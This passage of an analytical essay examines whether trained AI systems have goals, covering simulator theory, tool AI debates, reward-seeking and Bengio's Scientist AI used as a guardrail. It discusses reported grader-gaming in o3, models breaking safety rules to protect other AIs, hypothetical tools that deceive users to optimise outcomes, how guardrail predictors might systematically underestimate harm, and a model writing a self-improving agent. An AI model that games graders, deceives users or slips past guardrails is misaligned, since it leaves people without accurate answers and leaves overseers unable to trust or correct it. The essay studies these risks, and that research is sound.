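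None of this shows whether a language model *aims* to predict well. Counting characters would help a network with that aim, but training would also favor counting in a network with no aims at all. The line-break study shows how the network makes a prediction, but it doesn't test what purpose, if any, the network has in making it.

Alexander goes further and argues that people are predictors in the same sense as AIs. He relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. For example, you need to know that tigers pounce to predict what you will see and feel when you meet one. Alexander calls this process a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction, and admits that he oversimplifies when he uses it to explain how children learn to add.

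A critic who doubts that the brain learns mainly in this way can reject the comparison, and *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which translates between a related theory of the brain and the ideas in *Simulators*, finds that the two overlap only partly. But Alexander's argument about levels requires only that a training process can judge a system by one criterion while the system works in terms of other things. The line-break study supports this without any claim about brains.

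### Characters with goals

Shanahan describes a simple way to turn a bare predictor into a chatbot. Before the user's question, the developer inserts hidden text that introduces a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI and gives some sample answers. A likely continuation is then what such an AI would say, so the assistant is in effect a character in a script that the network is continuing.

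*Simulators* builds a general view on this idea. It calls the network a simulator and the people and things in its text *simulacra*. The laws of physics govern both rocks and people with plans, but they don't share the people's plans. Similarly, if the prompt describes a desperate smuggler with radioactive cargo, the network can write the smuggler's plans for bribes and visas, but it will also write the smuggler's arrest if the story seems to be leading to it. It would be strange to say that the network wants to get across the border, as the smuggler does.

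janus calls the general claim the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives whatever, and can make them as competent as its own abilities allow. A better predictor need not write about better planners, because much of the text it learned from records people being forgetful or irrational.

Gwern has suggested that people who use such a model for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that this adds an actor behind the roles, and nothing so far requires one. We could also describe physics as an agent that cares only about obeying the laws of physics, but we would learn nothing from it.

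The simulator view explains why a pretrained model can produce text that pursues a goal for one prompt and text that pursues the opposite goal for the next. The view assumes that training gave the network the prediction objective and no other. janus includes this condition, saying that the network is a simulator *insofar as* it is inner-aligned. Saying that language models are simulators because their makers trained them to predict drops the condition and infers the pursued objective from the training objective.

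The view also fits chat models less well. janus published the essay in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and was describing models that had only been pretrained. Later training changes the network's parameters so that one character, the assistant, appears in almost every conversation. If the character always has the same aims, it matters much less whether we attribute them to the character or to the network. janus also cites an argument by the writer Veedrac that a model's outputs can have the same effects as a dangerous agent's actions even if the model doesn't care about those effects.

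Researchers could partly test whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is writing by asking it to write as characters with conflicting goals and checking whether any preference persists across all of them. A goal that disappears when the character changes probably belonged to the character. The late o3 checkpoint's attention to its grader is harder to attribute to a character, because it grew during reinforcement learning and appeared in many different tasks without any prompt asking for a character who cared about grading.

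### More than a predictor

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare language models with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer added colors and molds to make it a better toy, so it is now a toy. They contrast it with WD-40, which people use as a lubricant, though its makers designed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed the basic product much to suit the new use. Chat models are like Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice. Even if a language model does more than predict, it doesn't follow that it has goals.

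The comparison with Play-Doh is a good argument that answering questions is now part of what chat models are for. But in the terms Hubinger and colleagues use, it shows a change of purpose, and a thing can have a purpose without having a goal, just as Play-Doh is meant to amuse people without trying to.

Lin similarly distinguishes competence from agency. Connecting a language model to genetics databases raised its score on a genomics test to 0.83, while the best model without such tools scored 0.44. Anyone who judged the system by its next-token loss would have underestimated it. But Lin denies that current models have unified intentions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

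Behavior that looks goal-directed often has another explanation. If a prompt gives a model a goal and the model deceives someone to achieve it, the prompt already explains the deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this argument and states that no known experiment on deception has established that the objective was the model's own. The paper also counts training as an outside source of objectives, which seems too strict. People's goals have causes too, and if training built an objective into the model's parameters and that objective guides its behavior, then the model pursues it.

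We can usually guess an animal's goal, since animals need to eat, mate and avoid predators. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have no such starting point for language models, and that a model which only produces text gives us little evidence of its goals. If it makes two contradictory statements, we can't check which one it acts on. The paper suggests that models that take actions, or that learn by reinforcement in an environment, might be more informative to study.

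## How do arguments about tool AI slide between the two objectives?

Some people hope to build AI that has no goals, which they usually call tool AI. The program gives answers or does a bounded task, and people decide what to do with the results. Anyone who argues for tool AI has to be clear about whether the training objective, the program's design or the trained system lacks goals, because a claim about one doesn't automatically hold for the others. If the trained system only produces text, it gives us little evidence of its goals.

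### A route planner that wants nothing

The idea of tool AI became well known through Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), though Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to a 2011 discussion. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and he was explaining why it didn't recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent maximizing a utility function.

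Karnofsky's model of a tool is Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky compares the "underlying instruction set" of a tool with that of an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what the action would lead to and which other actions would score well. He says the tool has "no driving utility function of any kind" and that it is a category error to describe it as wanting something.

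Some people had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a way of acting on the world. He answered that a tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, it can explain why and leave the decision to the user.

Karnofsky is therefore making a claim about design, which holds only if programmers can separate the calculation from the action. He thought nearly all software met this condition, but he conceded that some paths to advanced AI, such as enhancing a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. His argument doesn't rely on a training objective, so it would be unfair to accuse him of confusing the training objective with the one a system pursues.

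The route planner is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so it has a goal, but that goal concerns routes and not the driver. This is enough for Karnofsky, who is worried about trickery, because tricking someone into taking a route would not further the goal of a program that only ranks routes.

The argument gets much weaker if someone applies it to a trained network:

> Nobody specified a goal for S. Therefore S has no goal.

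The missing premise is that a system can have only the goals that somebody specified. For a route planner, we can support something like this premise by reading the code. It doesn't hold for trained networks in general, since nobody specified that the chest-opening agent should hoard keys. To repair the argument for a particular network, one would have to show that its training couldn't have produced a goal, or search for one and find nothing, using a method that would probably have found it.

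Looking back at Karnofsky's essay after the language model GPT-3 came out, one commenter thought the distinction between tools and agents had turned out to be hard to maintain. The commenter compared agency to insecurity in software, which is there by default and hard to keep out. This is an impression, but if it is right, people who say that a capable network is only a tool bear the burden of proof.

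### Optimizing the explanation

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky the same year. He accepted that a planner of this kind might be the best approach, but he didn't think it was obviously safe, or that software naturally takes this form. Computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval, and trading programs buy and sell too quickly for a person to approve each order.

His main concern was the step in which the tool explains its plan. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but it could explain the move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people could not check for themselves how the protein folds. Because they would have to take such answers on faith, designers would be tempted to make the tool favor plans that people understand. The tool would then be choosing its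 output partly by its effect on the user.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from one of his readers, in which somebody asks a tool AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the disease is incurable and death is near, because it predicts that a patient who reads this will commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

The route planner can be used to show what changes. Suppose the fastest route takes 30 minutes but looks odd, so only 40% of drivers would take it after an accurate description. The others would take their usual route, which takes 45 minutes. The average journey is then

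0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 45 = 39 minutes.

If the program falsely reported that the usual road was closed, everyone would take the odd route and the average would fall to 30 minutes. A program that scores routes would still describe the odd route accurately, because its calculation doesn't include how drivers respond to the description. A program that scores *messages* by the journeys that follow would display the false report, even though it too does nothing except display information.

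One reader thought Yudkowsky was still describing an agent. This reader saw a tool as a decision aid, such as a program that takes medical data and suggests a diagnosis, and saw nothing sinister in a standard route-finding algorithm. That seems right about route finding, but Yudkowsky's worry applies to tools whose answers people can't check and whose explanations have been optimized for their effect on people. Chat models may fit this description better than Google Maps does, because their developers reward answers that people approve of. We can't tell from the reward alone whether such a model aims at approval.

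Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a useful tool could leave the user's reactions out of what it optimizes. Both were arguing about designs, so neither was inferring a trained system's goals from its training objective.

### Services, and the agents that training produces

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) looks at the whole process of developing AI instead of a single program. He observes that studies of superintelligence have usually imagined the AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He prefers to study how people produce AI systems through research and development, and how those systems provide services by performing tasks.

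Drexler said in a talk that a technology base isn't inherently an agent, and that agents are among the useful products it can provide. His claim about the absence of goals therefore applies to the collection of services as a whole, which needn't act like one agent with one objective, and not to every trained system. Any particular service might still contain a planner with its own goal.

Drexler also uses the distinction between a training process and its product to defend his side. People who expect advanced AI to maximize a utility function can point to reinforcement learning as a simple version of this. Drexler grants that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of utility maximizers, but he says that, in current practice, reinforcement-learning systems are typically distinct from the agents they produce. When training covers many tasks, he writes, rewards "serve not as sources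 of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". Turner made a very similar argument three years later.

Drexler adds that the reinforcement-learning system itself provides rewards rather than seeking them. He describes such systems as running instances of algorithms that evolve in competition with others. One reader took this to mean that developers can revise the reward as they go, so they needn't get it right before a single enormous training run.

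This is a good answer to the claim that training on reward must produce a reward-seeker. But it doesn't tell us what the resulting agents do value, so it doesn't show that they value nothing or value only their assigned tasks. Drexler's "typically" also describes practice in 2019. The experiments on o3 suggest that a model can become more attentive to its grader over a long training run, so we need experiments on each new kind of system to learn whether rewards are still only signals.

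### A predictor designed without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more specific design called Scientist AI. Cohen is the researcher behind the argument about the box and the camera. The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The weight of each theory is proportional to

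prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

and, as in AIXI, shorter theories get a higher prior probability. The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, and one predicts that an action will be harmless while the other predicts a disaster. Ordinary training might produce a network that confidently adopts either theory. The Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of disaster.

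Researchers could use this system to help with science. It could also act as a *guardrail*, blocking another AI's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency has three ingredients: intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They intend the Scientist AI to have few affordances and no goal-directedness. They say it resembles a classifier in this respect, or a language model that has only been pretrained.

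Their reason for saying that a classifier isn't goal-directed refers to its loss, which is of the same kind as a language model's. The classifier has no goal "as that learning objective is a natural consequence of making observations". Here the reason is about the training objective, but the conclusion is about the trained classifier:

> The training objective of S favors no outcome in the world. Therefore S favors no outcome in the world.

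To be valid, this needs the premise that a neutral training objective can only produce neutral systems. Their next example makes it easier to see why that needs support. They say that a classifier does have a preference if its training gives one class twice as much weight as another. Suppose that half of all pictures of a certain blurry kind show cats, and that errors on cats count double. The lowest average loss then comes from giving "cat" a probability of

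(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 2/3

instead of 1/2. The lopsided loss has produced a lopsided answer. But a classifier that overestimates how many pictures show cats needn't prefer a world with more cats in it. If an uneven loss doesn't show that a network prefers some outcome, an even one doesn't show that it has no preference.

This passage is only part of the case Bengio and colleagues make. In the same paper, they use the agent that ran past the coin to show that an AI can learn a goal other than the one its reward specified. They also worry that a language model trained only on text may take on the goals of the people it imitates, including self-preservation. They discuss at length how agency might emerge in the Scientist AI despite its design.

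### One right answer to each question

Bengio and colleagues make a better argument when they say that the training objective has a unique solution. In the red-door maze, two policies with different goals earned the same reward, whereas for the Scientist AI, the data and the prior determine one correct probability for each question. A predictor at the optimum could not choose answers for their effects, and one that distorted its answers to influence events would have a higher loss. This supplies much of the missing premise.

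They identify two exceptions. The first is when a question assumes something that has zero probability. The formula for the answer then divides zero by zero, and every answer is equally good. The second is when people act on a forecast. Several forecasts may then each come true if published, as with the bank, and the predictor could effectively choose between them.

One can deal with the second problem by asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that somebody deletes the answer before anyone reads it. The predictor then has to describe a world that its answer doesn't affect. But if this assumption contradicts the training data, the first problem returns. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest having a second copy of the system assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would be harmful.

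They also want each question to go to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier questions, since an agent needs to keep track of its goal and its situation. This removes one way of pursuing a long plan, but a network could still carry a goal in its parameters, which are the same in every copy.

Another concern is that a theory in the world model might contain hidden instructions. Adding 10 bits of them would divide the theory's prior probability by 1,024, and a working agenda would probably take many more than 10. This strong penalty on long theories doesn't directly restrict what the inference machine computes, because the inference machine is itself a trained network. Bengio and colleagues argue that planning a takeover would use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

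That argument works if planning is useless for prediction. But Hubinger and colleagues thought that the need to predict people might lead a network to learn planning, and the Scientist AI has to predict dangerous agents as well as people. The network wouldn't necessarily plan on its own behalf, just as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal anything. Still, the computation needed for planning might already be there, so misusing it could take less extra computation than the argument assumes.

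### How wrong a predictor can be

Bengio and colleagues accept that a real network would only approximate the correct probabilities. In a guardrail, even a slight error can matter. Suppose that an action has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and that the guardrail blocks anything above 1%. A predictor that reports 0.9% would let the action through. Under the loss used to train language models, its average loss on such cases is about 0.103, compared with about 0.098 for a predictor that reports 2%. If such cases are one in a thousand, the error adds only 0.000005 to the average loss over all cases, so training might never remove it.

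Random errors of this size wouldn't amount to a goal, because they would block some safe actions and permit some harmful ones. To pursue a goal, a predictor would have to make errors that all favored the same outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the Scientist AI design further, centers its safety argument on this point, arguing that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It then proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous with its guardrails in place. The proof assumes that such patterns of error are rare among networks at the start of training, and it relies on further assumptions about how training proceeds.

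The paper rejects the idea that a system can have only the goals that somebody specified. It warns that training for results in the world may introduce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. Its method prevents the consequences of publishing a prediction from ever counting as a reward. It therefore makes a claim about the trained system, but states the assumptions about training that the claim depends on.

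Training doesn't directly reward coordinated underestimates of harm, but this is less reassuring than it may sound, because the chest-opening agent learned to pursue keys without being directly rewarded for them. There is less reason to worry about the predictor than about that agent, since underestimating harm would tend to raise the predictor's loss. Researchers could test the assumption that coordinated underestimates are rare by training many predictors from different starting points and checking whether their errors about harm cluster on questions where a low estimate would get some action approved. If the errors looked independent across a large and varied set of questions, that would be real evidence for the assumption.

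*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the predictor would fit into a larger system. If an agentic program proposed installing a software patch, for example, a "deliberately non-agentic Predictor" would forecast the likely consequences. The word "deliberately" describes what the designers intend, and only the further argument about training can show that they would succeed. The paper also suggests that current models may have absorbed human drives from the text they imitate, which could explain why some have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. The Scientist AI should avoid this by treating a sentence in its data as something a person wrote and estimating whether it is true, instead of learning to write like that person.

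### From reward to reward maximizer

People who warn about AI agents sometimes make the reverse mistake:

> Training selected S for earning high reward. Therefore S tries to maximize reward.

Bengio and colleagues come close to sliding between the two objectives when they explain why they want an alternative to agents. They write that a trained reinforcement-learning agent "continues trying to act so as to maximize the rewards it anticipates", even if no rewards ever arrive. They state this as a general fact, but the coin example in their paper makes it doubtful. The agent in that example ran straight through the permeable wall, past the point where its critic predicted the most reward, which counts against the explanation that it ran to the end of the level because it anticipated a reward there.

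Their argument that a smart agent would seize control of its reward is more careful, because it is about an agent that already wants reward. But like Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, it leaves open whether training produces such agents.

In one analogy used in arguments about tool AI, the agent is like a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and, once it is big enough, realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. But a bear wants fish before anyone trains it, which is why fish work as a reward. A network's reward is a number, which can change the network's parameters without the network wanting anything. The analogy therefore assumes that the agent wants reward, which is the point in dispute.

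The argument needs the further premise that, of all the policies a given training process could produce, only those that pursue reward itself would earn enough of it to be selected. *Physics of RL* gives reasons why highly varied training might make this more plausible. Evidence that a model pursues reward has to come from cases where getting the reward and doing the task require different behavior, such as when a model gives up the task to get the reward, or changes its behavior when it learns that its grader rewards something else. The tests on o3 found some evidence of the second kind in one training run. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously for similar systems, but not to claim that it holds for every system trained with reinforcement learning.

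Part of the problem is vocabulary. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Turner points out that reinforcement learning researchers call the networks they train "agents" by convention. Anyone who uses the word while asking which kinds of training produce agents has already assumed an answer. He recommends the neutral word "policy", but this doesn't entirely solve the problem, because Bengio and colleagues define a policy as "the strategy used by an agent to achieve its goals or maximize its rewards".

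Defenders of tool AI have to meet the same standard of evidence. The bottle cap example shows that a system can lack goals, but it is no more evidence that a particular model lacks them than a reward function is evidence that a particular model wants reward.

### A program for getting paperclips

Suppose we could establish that a system had no goals. The writer Veedrac argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that it might still be dangerous. The essay tells the story of a developer who has built an extremely capable language model and believes it is safe. Some of the developer's reasons concern the model's abilities, such as having no memory and being able to think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. Others move from training to goals. The model answers as well as it can "because that's what it's trained to do", and planning across several outputs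 would be "directly at odds with its trained goal". The argument is roughly this:

> Training scored S only on predicting text. Therefore S pursues nothing beyond the text it is producing.

This would need the premise that any more distant goal would have lowered the model's score in training. But a preference for easy text that affected only the model's own writing wouldn't have lowered the score, as we saw with the alphabet and the random digits. To support the premise for a particular model, we would have to let it produce many connected outputs and check whether it steers them towards anything that a single output doesn't reveal.

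Veedrac grants the developer's conclusion anyway. The developer asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each idea, and run that code.

The model can write this program without having a goal of making paperclips. It only needs to recognize that language models can write useful code and that a program of this kind might work. The goal comes from the developer's question, but the program is a simple agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it.

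If the developer ran it, it might crash or order far too many paperclips. In a more extreme version, some of the copies it calls detect poor coordination in their work and write programs to improve it. Better programs replace worse ones until a self-improving system forms around the model, although the model itself gets no smarter. Veedrac stresses that nobody trained the model to build such a system.

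This is a counterexample to another tempting inference:

> S pursues nothing. Therefore it is safe to use what S produces.

The missing premise is that only a system's own goals can make its outputs harmful. A printed recipe for a poison refutes it, since the recipe can help someone cause harm but has no goals. Makers of predictors also reject the premise. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and reporting back the results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that its guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system.

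Veedrac also makes a much stronger claim, that all models will eventually kill people through agents, whatever the models were like at first. The story doesn't establish this, because a lot has to go right before a few scripts become a self-improving system, as Veedrac partly acknowledges. A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents an intuition as an argument, and rejected the idea that agency is independent of the power to optimize. That may be a fair objection to the stronger claim, but the counterexample doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only one harmful plan from a system without goals.

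### Declining to run it

Defenders of tools can reply that someone has to run the program. In the main version of Veedrac's story, the developer reads the code, understands it, and decides not to run it. Veedrac concedes that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the developer to run it. This is a large concession, because a model with no goals has no motive to disguise the code, argue about the decision, or try again later with a more innocent-looking program. Karnofsky's original point was the same: a tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but we have no reason to expect it to deceive us deliberately when it displays the results.

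People can also limit the kinds of questions they ask. One participant in the discussion of Veedrac's essay gave the example of an extremely precise measurement. The abilities needed to make it might be dangerous, but the result is just a number. Another participant replied that such an output is safe mainly because a measurement leaves so little freedom for anything else. If so, restricting a tool to narrow outputs helps, and Bengio and colleagues do roughly this by having the inference machine return only probabilities.

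Veedrac anticipates some of these restrictions. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests using a different one. If the developer asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice might lead to self-replicating machines that someone could misuse, or to computers so cheap that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. In each case a person still has to act on the advice and could refuse. But to refuse for the right reasons, that person would have to understand what the advice would lead to, and Yudkowsky's protein example shows how hard that could become.

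If people can't judge a plan themselves, they will need another system to judge it. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and they would use a Scientist AI as the guardrail, even for another Scientist AI. Two copies with the same training could easily share a mistake about which plans are harmful. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls on the whole system, which would give people a chance of catching an error that both copies make.
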